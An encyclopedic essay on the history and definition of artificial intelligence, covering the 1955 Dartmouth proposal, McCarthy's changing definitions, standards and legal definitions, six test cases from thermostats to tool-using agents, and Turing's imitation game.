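# How Artificial Intelligence Has Been Defined, from the Dartmouth Workshop to the Agent Definition and the Law

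## What exactly is being defined?

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) can refer to a field of research, the computer systems that field produces, or an ability that people attribute to some of those systems. The term dates from 1955, when four researchers used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. It still has no generally accepted definition. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence alone.

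Physics and biology have no agreed definition either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out, and physicists work without one. The disagreement matters more in AI, partly because researchers treat the definition as a description of what they are trying to build, and partly because legislators now use the term to assign legal duties.

### A field, a system and a property

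Dictionaries record all three uses. Dictionary.com defines *artificial intelligence* as a capacity of a computer or program for operations "analogous to learning and decision making in humans", a machine or program with that capacity, or the branch of computer science that designs such things. Some disputes about the definition of AI are between people who have different uses in mind.

John McCarthy, who wrote the Dartmouth proposal with three others, defined AI as a field. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) calls it "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". That is a fair account of what people in AI laboratories do, but it doesn't cover an individual system such as a spam filter. A statute that used this definition would regulate university departments but not the filter. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this problem by defining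 the field and the system separately. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines "artificial intelligence" only as a discipline, and defines an "AI system" as an engineered system that generates "outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set.

A definition of an AI system, in turn, gives little information about the property of intelligence. Under the ISO/IEC wording, a filter that catches half of all junk mail is as much an AI system as one that catches nearly all of it. On McCarthy's account, however, intelligence is a matter of degree. He defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and thought it a mistake to ask whether a machine is intelligent as a yes-or-no question. In his view, intelligence involves many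 mechanisms, researchers understand some of them, and a program that does impressive things with those should count as "somewhat intelligent".

Wang's own proposal defines the property of intelligence as, roughly, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had promised to mark out a research area but had delivered a theory of intelligence. The objection is a good one, because a researcher who improves a face detector works in AI by almost anyone's account, even if the detector never adapts after it ships. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, denied that AI is a "thing" to be built at all. He preferred a looser definition from a 2016 Stanford report, in which AI is "a science and a set of computational technologies" inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. This definition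 covers two of the three uses, which suits a public report but would be little help to a court considering a particular product.

### Kinds of definition, and how each goes wrong

A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word, and a counterexample refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from the stricter class that have no possible ones. The difference matters in AI because engineers keep building machines that were previously only possible counterexamples. A definition that fitted every machine in existence in 1990 may fail today even though the word's meaning has not changed. For Wang, the dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a paper is within the journal's scope, but researchers cannot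 use it to plan their work.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word, whether or not earlier speakers used it that way. Contracts often contain such definitions. Nobody can refute a stipulation by pointing to usage, but it can be self-contradictory, and readers can slip back into the word's ordinary sense.

A working definition, in Wang's sense, falls between reporting how a term is used and stipulating a new meaning. It prescribes what a researcher will mean by the term, and therefore what the researcher will try to build. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of definition an "explication". It replaces an inexact everyday concept with an exact one, keeping the central uses and dropping some others. Carnap held that an explication is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. The usual example of a successful one is Alan Turing's replacement of the rough idea of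 an "effective procedure" with an exact account of what an idealised machine can compute. An effective procedure was understood as a method that a clerk could follow step by step without ingenuity. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Turing's account as the paradigm case. Nobody has done the same for intelligence, and according to Wang the existing working definitions are incompatible with one another.

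A working definition fails when it leads researchers to pursue a poor target. A successful one can also do harm, and Stone worries that a narrow definition gives its supporters a way to dictate what "counts" as AI. Even a good definition doesn't last forever. Rapaport notes that scientists first conceived of atoms as indivisible and kept the word after learning that atoms could be divided.

A legal definition is a stipulation, so the drafters of a statute may give "AI system" any meaning they like, and a company covered by that meaning acquires legal duties. The definition fails if it gives those duties to the wrong people, or if nobody can tell in advance who will have them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and standards and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model" and related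 terms. The boundary between the two was often unclear, although the European Union's AI Act places different obligations on the providers of each.

### Tests of a good definition

Wang chooses among working definitions using four requirements that Carnap drew up in 1950 for an exact concept of probability: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

Similarity keeps the definition on its subject. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines someone defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. That definition would be exact and simple, but it would measure running speed rather than intelligence. According to Wang, similarity means that the definition must apply to an ordinary human being, since the word was first used for people, and must not rule out animal or machine intelligence by definition. It should not include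 ordinary programs for sorting or arithmetic, which most people do not consider intelligent, and it can ignore advertisers who write "intelligent" when they mean "better". Similarity need not be perfect. Carnap's example was "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them and proved more useful to science.

An exact definition must draw a sharp boundary or, where intelligence is a matter of degree, provide a way to determine the degree. Wang therefore rules out definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining those terms first. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines artificial intelligence as "Non-biological intelligence", which leaves "intelligence" unexplained. Mathematical notation helps only partly, since people still argue about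 how to apply probability even though its axioms completely fix its mathematics.

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it lets scientists state many general laws. Wang asks, more practically, that a definition tell researchers which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen concedes that only later science can settle whether a concept was fruitful, so the test is of limited use when someone has to choose a concept. Wang values simplicity because simpler concepts are easier to use.

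The four requirements conflict, and Wang accepts that the final choice is a compromise in which each researcher weights them subjectively. His own definition, for example, is short enough to seem simple, but it is not exact. Stone complained that its phrase "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. Carnap's list also omits a requirement that matters for law, that an inspector or a judge be able to apply the definition to a product. Sun and colleagues therefore took criteria from legal drafting as well as from terminology standards.

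Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive if it covers things it should not, and under-inclusive if it misses things it should cover. These are the most common ways a definition fails. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park and defines a vehicle as anything with wheels. The definition is over-inclusive because it covers prams, and under-inclusive because it misses snowmobiles. Both terms assume a view about what the definition should cover. For a dictionary that view comes from usage, and for a statute it comes from the harm the legislature wants to prevent, so the same sentence can be a good definition in one and a bad definition in the other.

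### The technical vocabulary

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Every computer program runs algorithms, though in everyday speech "the algorithm" often means something clever or sinister. Even programs that give only approximate answers run them. AI researchers have relied from the start on shortcuts called heuristics, and Rapaport points out that a heuristic is itself an algorithm, one that solves a related problem whose solution is "good enough" for the original.

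A program's behaviour can be written by hand or learned from examples. With hand-coded rules, a programmer writes down what to do in each kind of situation, such as moving a message to the junk folder if it contains a certain phrase. In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure, which adjusts a set of numbers (the parameters) until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. In a toy case from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on AI, the task is to find the function that maps the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the outputs 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Squaring fits, but so do infinitely many other functions, so the test of learning is whether the program gives the right output for an input that was not among the examples.

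A large language model is a neural network built by machine learning, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that typically has billions of parameters. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It produces text by predicting one fragment, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next.

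A language model is an example of an AI model, the component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with the software, interfaces and tools that make it usable. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the system was ChatGPT and the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The distinction mattered in 2023, when the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the restriction applied to the system, but the contested data may already have affected the model, and changing the website could not undo that effect.

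Their definition of a model, trained parameters plus an architecture, suits neural networks but would exclude a program written by hand. The Singapore glossary defines a model more broadly, as a computer program "often", and so not always, created by learning from data.

### Six test cases

Definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same examples. The six examples below range from a wall-mounted device to software that can operate a computer.

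A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a set point and off when it rises above it. Older thermostats do this with a metal strip that bends as it warms, and run no program. Hardly anyone calls a thermostat intelligent, but it is a hard case for a definition based on sensing, acting and goals, because it has a simple version of each. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. He thought this legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, but most useful for machines whose workings we understand poorly, and we understand thermostats well.

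The second case is linear regression in a spreadsheet. A user has one column of floor areas and another of house prices, and the spreadsheet fits a line, price = a + b × area, choosing a and b to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The user can then enter a new floor area and get a predicted price. The parameters a and b come from data, as in machine learning, and ISO/IEC list regression as an example of an AI task. But the method of least squares was in print by 1805, a century and a half before the Dartmouth proposal, and few people who draw a trend line think they are using AI. The case is hard because anyone who defines AI to include larger learned models needs a reason to exclude a model with only two parameters.

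One test case is a hand-coded chess program, which does not learn. Programmers write in the rules of the game, a formula for scoring positions (with a set value for each piece, for example) and a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies. An algorithm for perfect chess is easy to specify but far too slow to run, so they also add ways of cutting the search short. The strongest chess engines now use learned scoring, but the older type is the one considered here. History favors calling it AI, since chess was a central problem of early AI, and Turing wrote a chess program before any computer could run it, working through the code by hand. The way the program works is a reason for doubt. McCarthy granted in 2007 that there was "some AI" in chess machines, but he attributed their strength mainly to brute force and reckoned that beating a world champion that way meant examining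 200 million positions a second.

The developer of a learned spam filter starts with thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or wanted. Training gives each word a weight based on how strongly it indicates junk. When a new message arrives, the filter adds up the weights, converts the total into a probability and moves the message to the junk folder if the probability is high enough. Among the simpler systems, this one comes closest to being a clear case of AI, because it learns from examples and makes decisions about messages nobody has seen before. It also helps distinguish AI as a kind of system from intelligence as a property, since many people would agree that the filter is an AI system but hesitate to call it intelligent.

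A chatbot is a large language model that people use through a text box. In the plain version considered here, the model only replies to what the user types. It cannot look anything up, and its replies have effects only if a person acts on them. A chatbot easily counts as AI in present-day usage, because it is what many people picture when they hear the term. It is harder to classify under definitions that require a machine to act on its surroundings, because it is unclear whether producing text is an action. Definitions that require a goal are also hard to apply, because the goal could belong to the model, the company or the user.

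In the last case, the same kind of model uses tools. Additional software carries out any commands in the model's output (search the web, run this code, send this email) and feeds the results back to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Developers call such a system an "AI agent", and the Singapore glossary reserves that term for AI that plans, works through several steps and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. Textbooks use "agent" far more widely, for anything that receives input from an environment and acts on it. Hardly anyone doubts that the tool-using system is AI, but it is hard to decide what counts as part of it. The model inside may be identical, parameter for parameter, to the one in the chatbot. A definition based only on the model therefore can't distinguish the two systems, while one based on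 the whole system has to specify how much of the surrounding software it includes, and which of the accounts and permissions the user has handed over.

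## What did McCarthy and the Dartmouth workshop say artificial intelligence was?

The sentences often quoted as Dartmouth's founding definition of artificial intelligence come from three documents written over some fifty years. In August 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used the name in a funding proposal that stated a conjecture about intelligence but gave no definition. In 1956 McCarthy put a one-sentence working definition at the head of a mailing list. The phrase "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" comes from a question-and-answer page for lay readers that he revised in 2007.

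### The conjecture of 1955

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months. They conjectured that, in principle, people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wrote of "the artificial intelligence problem" without explaining the term. The closest they came to a definition was a list of aims, which were to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves.

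Unlike a definition, a conjecture can turn out to be false. The Dartmouth conjecture combines two claims, that each feature of intelligence can be described precisely and that such a description is enough to build a machine from. The words "in principle" mean that the conjecture can be true however long the machine takes to build or however much it costs. The conjecture is only that a machine can "simulate" intelligence, so a philosopher who thinks that no machine could really be intelligent can still accept it.

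To refute the Dartmouth conjecture, someone would have to find a feature of intelligence that cannot be described precisely. Some critics have looked for one in the results of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that no algorithm is guaranteed to solve every problem in certain areas of mathematics. People solve problems in those areas all the time. McCarthy replied in 2007 that people aren't guaranteed to solve every problem there either, so the theorems don't show that people have an ability machines must lack.

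Whether large language models support the conjecture depends on what counts as a description. Nobody has written down the rules by which a chatbot composes a paragraph. Its developers precisely described a learning procedure, and that procedure set the parameters. Language models are very good evidence for the conjecture if a precise description of the learning is enough, but their success doesn't support it if a person must be able to read and understand the description. The organisers' wording suits the looser reading, since they named learning first.

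Some of the six test cases are evidence for the conjecture, though it does not sort them into AI and non-AI. The chess program is the clearest example, because programmers described how to look ahead through moves and replies, and a machine then did it. The spreadsheet's regression is also evidence if fitting a line to data is an elementary kind of learning, because mathematicians had described precisely how to do it by 1805. The thermostat is evidence only if keeping a room at a steady temperature is a feature of intelligence.

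### Seven problems and four machines

The organisers divided the artificial intelligence problem into seven parts, beginning with programming. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". On language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. On this view, forming a generalisation means admitting a new word together with rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. They also asked how hypothetical neurons could be arranged to form concepts, a question on which several groups already had partial results.

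The fourth problem was "the size of a calculation". If a machine can check any proposed answer to a problem, it can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. This is very inefficient, and measuring how inefficient would require a theory of the complexity of functions. Computer scientists later developed such a theory, but McCarthy said in 2007 that it had contributed less to AI than people had hoped. The remaining problems were self-improvement, forming abstractions from sensory data, and creativity. The organisers thought a truly intelligent machine would probably try to improve itself. They suggested that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness guided by intuition, but admitted that this idea was "clearly incomplete".

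The list would make a poor definition because it mixes abilities, such as using language, with possible means, such as neuron nets, and with a branch of mathematics. The hand-coded chess program uses no language, forms no concepts and does not improve itself. It fits only the general aim of solving problems "now reserved for humans", where "now" means 1955.

Each organiser also attached a statement of what he wanted to work on, and two of these describe a machine that senses its surroundings, models them and acts. Minsky started with a machine that has input and output channels and learns by trial and error. Given a criterion of success or failure, a trainer could get it to show "goal-seeking" behaviour. He then changed the criterion from producing a desired pattern at the output channel to carrying out some manipulation in an environment. For that the machine would need "motor abstractions",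 which relate its outputs to changes in the environment, and it would have to sense those changes to use them. By pairing what it did with what it sensed, the machine would learn to predict the results of its actions and gradually build an abstract model of its environment. It could then explore a problem inside the model before trying anything outside. Minsky expected its outward experiments to look so clever that an observer would have to call them "imaginative".

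Rochester took a similar idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had suggested in 1943 that the brain builds little engines that simulate its surroundings. Data from the environment produce abstractions, which combine with a person's habits or drives to supply a goal and a suggested action. The engine predicts where the action will lead, and the person goes ahead if the prediction matches the goal. In noughts and crosses, the engine must also allow for the replies of the opponent, whom Rochester treated as part of the environment. He was mainly interested in problems that no reasonable action would solve. He thought solving them required randomness, but not of a crude kind. For example, a computer that ran a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps would probably produce chaos and then stop.

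The textbook agent definition, which came forty years later, requires only sensing and acting. Minsky and Rochester also asked for an internal model, which separates the thermostat from the chess program. The thermostat senses and acts but predicts nothing, whereas the chess program's search through moves and replies is close to one of Craik's engines.

The four organisers signed the same conjecture, but each had a different machine in mind. Shannon proposed to start by designing simple artificial environments, each with a brain model that could adapt to it, and work upwards. He observed that people discussing mechanised intelligence usually thought of the most advanced activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. McCarthy doubted that trial and error between the senses and the muscles would ever lead to very complicated behaviour. People seemed to manage complicated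 matters through language, so he planned to devise an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress.

### The choice of name

McCarthy explained the name in a short memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Shannon had been collecting papers for the volume *Automata Studies* (1956). Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian, and when he had to name the summer project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

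McCarthy was writing more than thirty years later and warned that he had not looked at any documents. He got some details wrong. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000, and he believed that Oliver Selfridge, a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had signed the proposal, but Selfridge is not among its four listed authors. The motive he gave is harder to check, but it fits what he wrote elsewhere.

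McCarthy also wanted to get away from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (1989) that cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, and that he had wished neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. The new name also changed which machines looked typical of the field. Cyberneticists studied how organisms and machines steer themselves towards a goal, so a thermostat would be a textbook example of their subject, but it is hard to say whether one counts as artificial intelligence.

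Other names in use included automata theory, complex information processing and "thinking machines", according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on the notes of her husband and other participants. British researchers held a symposium in 1958 on the "Mechanization of Thought Processes".

Some of these labels covered far more than McCarthy's did. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published a popular book called *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*. He counted as a mechanical brain any machine that handles information, moves it between its parts and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Every computer met this standard, as did a device with two light bulbs that his readers could build at home. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in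 Communications of the ACM, the Dartmouth group was retreating from this radical position when it counted only certain activities as thought, such as learning, forming concepts and using language.

### The summer of 1956

The foundation offered $7,500 and did not confirm the grant until December 1955. McCarthy recalled that most people had made summer plans by then. Robert Morison, who handled the application, called the grant a "modest gamble" on a field that his colleagues found hard to grasp.

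The workshop lasted roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, according to the notes of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher interested in how machines could learn to predict. Many other accounts say six weeks. Only Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty entries, but most people made short visits, and between three and eight attended on a typical day. They met on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one participant would usually lead a discussion of his own work.

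Minsky had predicted that, before the project started, the group would reach "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but it did not. In May, McCarthy had told the foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations. By 7 August he was asking whether it would work on chess instead. Shannon was interested but doubted that chess had much to do with artificial intelligence, Rochester would go along if nothing better came up, and Minsky was "very much against" it and preferred geometry. The group never adopted a common project, and no one wrote a report.

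They also did not agree on a definition. *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of Ray Solomonoff's workshop papers, gives some idea of how far the new name had spread. Minsky called one of his papers "A Framework for an Artificial Intelligence", and McCarthy wrote one on his approach to "the AI Problem". Other titles in the box mention deductive logic, inductive inference or Turing machines.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had the most to show at Dartmouth, but they did not use McCarthy's name, artificial intelligence, for their work. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theory Machine, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic and used heuristics to abandon unpromising lines. McCarthy remembered it and Arthur Samuel's draughts program as the only work at Dartmouth with results from a running computer. He dated the first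 continuous research in AI to Newell and Simon's start in 1954, before the field had its name.

For some years afterwards Newell and Simon continued to call their subject "complex information processing". The term describes what happens inside a system without claiming that the system is intelligent. It applies equally to a person and a program, which suited two researchers who also studied human psychology. It would be hard to apply as a definition because it does not specify how complex the processing must be. A spam filter processes more information than a spreadsheet fitting one line, but both use simple arithmetic. Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or ran a payroll, and he did not treat complexity as the test.

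McCarthy thought his name for the field, "artificial intelligence", won because a field ought to state its long-term goal. He added that the organisations that resisted the name longest had contributed little, but that hardly describes Newell and Simon.

Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the workshop as "the birth of this field of research", but McCarthy called its direct scientific results meager, though he could trace a few to that summer. Minsky's idea of using diagrams to guide proofs led to a geometry program at IBM, and McCarthy's programming language, Lisp, owed something to the techniques of Newell, Simon and Shaw. He also believed that the meeting was the first to publicly emphasize programming computers as the way to AI, whereas most earlier workers had thought of building special machines. Ray Solomonoff privately concluded that he had met some interesting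 people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is".

### The working definition

After the summer, McCarthy circulated a list of people who wanted to receive documents on the subject. The Computer History Museum catalogues the list as a separate memorandum, *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (McCarthy, 1956). Above the names, McCarthy wrote that "for the present purpose" he took the artificial intelligence problem to be making a machine act in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

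A widely used copy of the 1955 proposal ends with this list, and readers have taken the two documents for one. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls call the sentence the "classic definition" and attribute it to the four organisers' proposal. Grace Solomonoff also quotes it as part of the proposal, but adds in a footnote that it is missing from Ray Solomonoff's copy. The 2006 reprint in *AI Magazine* omits it too, but the editors shortened the text, so the omission proves little. The list must be later than the proposal, because McCarthy wrote that it included people who had "participated in or visited" the workshop, which had not yet taken place in August 1955.

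Another mistake is to treat the conjecture as a definition. The introduction to *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) opens with the conjecture as an epigraph and inserts "[Artificial intelligence is]" before it. This would make artificial intelligence a belief about what machines can do, which nobody could build or regulate. The misdating is misleading in a subtler way, because it suggests that four founders agreed on the working definition before they met. One organiser wrote it as an explanation for the readers of a circular, and he limited it to the purpose at hand.

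McCarthy's definition is still useful, but it describes a problem for researchers, so applying it to a finished system means asking whether the system behaves as the problem requires. Only behaviour counts. People supply the standard for that behaviour, but the machine may work in any way, and nobody has to believe that it is intelligent. Turing's imitation test of 1950 also relies on behaviour, but a machine passes it by seeming human, which McCarthy did not require. In his later review, McCarthy recalled that the Dartmouth group had considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks.

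The phrase "would be called intelligent" is the weak point of the definition, because McCarthy did not specify who would judge the machine or how much they would know about it. W. Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist, raised a related problem in a talk at the workshop on 23 July. He had built the homeostat, an electromechanical device with four magnetic needles. Whenever a needle swung too far, the device rearranged its own connections until it found a stable arrangement. Ashby stressed that a simple machine looks extraordinary when part of its mechanism is hidden from the observer. Two people who see the same behaviour may therefore classify it differently because only one of them knows how the machine works.

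The human standard also works poorly for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse. In a 2007 discussion of intelligence tests, McCarthy noted that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with other intellectual abilities, but that the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. Under the 1956 wording, that computer would count as intelligent. The wording would also leave out recognising a chair or understanding a simple sentence, because nobody calls an adult intelligent for doing either. Yet such tasks were very hard for machines, and the organisers had listed language and forming concepts among their central problems.

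Among the test cases, the definition excludes the thermostat, because nobody would call a person intelligent for turning on the heating in a cold room. It clearly includes the chess program. The spreadsheet is harder to classify. Most people would call someone clever for working out a least-squares line by hand and using it to price a house, so the regression should count, although Simon would have excluded it along with the payroll. Whether the spam filter qualifies depends on how its task is described. Sorting junk mail is routine work for a person, but discovering from thousands of messages which words indicate junk would take some intelligence. The chatbot and the tool-using system both qualify easily, and the definition gives no reason to treat them differently, since a person who only answers letters can be as intelligent as one who also runs errands.

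### From behaviour to mechanisms and goals

By 1973 McCarthy was defining artificial intelligence differently. James Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist, had surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and divided it into practical automation, the study of the nervous system, and work on robots that was supposed to connect the two. McCarthy thought this division left out the main scientific activity. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) he called artificial intelligence the study of intellectual mechanisms "apart from applications" and apart from how humans or animals realise them.

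The change is large because the 1956 sentence leaves out mechanism. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy argued that how a problem is solved depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also complained that much AI research suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which a researcher would get a computer to do something new and publish that without explaining coherently how the program worked. Such work would solve the problem described on McCarthy's mailing list, but it would not be what he had come to regard as AI.

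In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy used the example of landing an aircraft to separate AI from conventional engineering by what the machine has to work out for itself. Conventional engineering could land a plane automatically on a straight, clear runway with radio signals to give its exact position. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip would need AI techniques, because the machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and check it for cows and potholes. The 1956 definition barely separates the two tasks, since a human pilot who did either would seem skilled.

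McCarthy's best-known definition, the one about science and engineering, is on the page dated November 2007. The page cites books from 1997 and 1998 and a reference work from 2003, so he probably added to it over several years, and it is uncertain when he first wrote the definition. The Dartmouth papers don't support quoting it as his view in 1955 or 1956. The definition also doesn't explain much alone, because "intelligent" depends on the next answer on the page, which defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

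By "computational part", McCarthy meant the contribution of information processing, as distinct from other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength, money and good eyesight. The definition no longer mentions humans. Yet on the same page, when he asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computational procedure they wanted to call intelligent. His definition does not provide a way to measure intelligence.

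McCarthy judged some procedures better than others. If a computer needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the mechanisms the task required. He regretted that competition had taken over computer chess, and compared it to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. A hand-coded chess program therefore only partly meets his standard, although it readily qualifies as artificial intelligence under the 1956 wording.

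The thermostat has a goal in the world, but an older one with a metal strip does hardly any computation. The spreadsheet computes but has no goal of its own, although it may supply part of the user's ability to get a good price for a house. The spam filter has a small amount of both goal and computation. McCarthy's definition improves most clearly on the 1956 definition when applied to the two language-model systems, because only the tool-using one can achieve goals in the world without a person to act for it. However, most of the computation may be the same in both, so the definition leaves open whether the tool-using system is more intelligent than the chatbot or has only gained a means of acting.

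## Can artificial intelligence be defined by comparison with people?

Textbook writers kept comparing machines with people after McCarthy had stopped. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995) became the field's standard textbook, sorted eight definitions from other books into a table of four groups. The columns separate definitions that measure a machine against people from those that measure it against an ideal they call rationality, which means doing the right thing given what the system knows. The rows separate definitions about thinking from those about behaviour.

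| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | *Thinking humanly.* Haugeland (1985): "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Bellman (1978): the automation of "activities that we associate with human thinking" | *Thinking rationally.* Charniak and McDermott (1985): "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models". Winston (1992): the study of "computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act" |
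| Acting | *Acting humanly.* Kurzweil (1990): the art of creating machines for "functions that require intelligence when performed by people" | *Acting rationally.* Poole and colleagues (1998): "the study of the design of intelligent agents". Nilsson (1998): a concern with "intelligent behavior in artifacts" |

The eighth definition, by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, belongs with Kurzweil's and depends on what people can still do better than computers.

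The table is widely used in the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it sorts the definitions only roughly. Winston's definition is in the row for thinking, though it ends with the word "act". Charniak and McDermott do not specify whose mental faculties they mean, so their definition could as easily go in the human column. Nilsson's wording doesn't support the Encyclopedia's claim that his 1998 textbook defines AI by the Turing test, which would move his definition to the human column too. *Mark's Fav Definitions of AI* (Maloof, 2015) quotes the definition at greater length, and it explains intelligent behaviour as perceiving, reasoning, learning, communicating and acting in complex environments, with no mention of people. Nilsson had mentioned them in a 1971 definition, listed in Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, which says that AI aims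 at machines for tasks "normally requiring human intelligence".

Russell and Norvig chose acting rationally for their own book for two reasons. First, it covers more than thinking rationally, because drawing correct conclusions is only one way to act well. Someone who touches a hot stove, for example, does better to pull back at once than to reason about it first. The second reason is an argument against defining AI by either human thought or human behaviour. Researchers can state a rational standard mathematically and derive designs that meet it, whereas human behaviour suits one particular environment and consists of everything that humans do. Russell and Norvig compared AI to aeronautics, which succeeded after the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels.

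That is good advice for researchers but a weaker argument about definitions. Before the Wright brothers, everybody could already recognise flight in birds, bats and insects. People are the only undisputed example of intelligence, so a definition that leaves them out must be based on some other idea of what intelligence is.

### Acting humanly

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it with a game. He argued that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd.

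A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the man. Both answer questions by typewriter or teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to cause a wrong identification. If asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but the man can make the same claims. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced his original question, whether machines can think, with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

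Read literally, Turing's imitation game has no fixed pass mark, because the machine has to do as well as a man pretending to be a woman. Most experimenters have simplified the game so that a machine and a person each claim to be the human. The often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly separates this forecast from the criterion. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, held to mark sixty years since Turing's death, whose organisers confused the two and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed.

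Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and he thought typed questions could cover almost any field of human endeavour. In his sample dialogue the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, and for a chess move. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing suggested that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

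Turing also raised the objection to his own test that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. Passing his test is therefore a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a definition of it. McCarthy later called the test one-sided for the same reason. He thought a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't know enough about people to imitate one.

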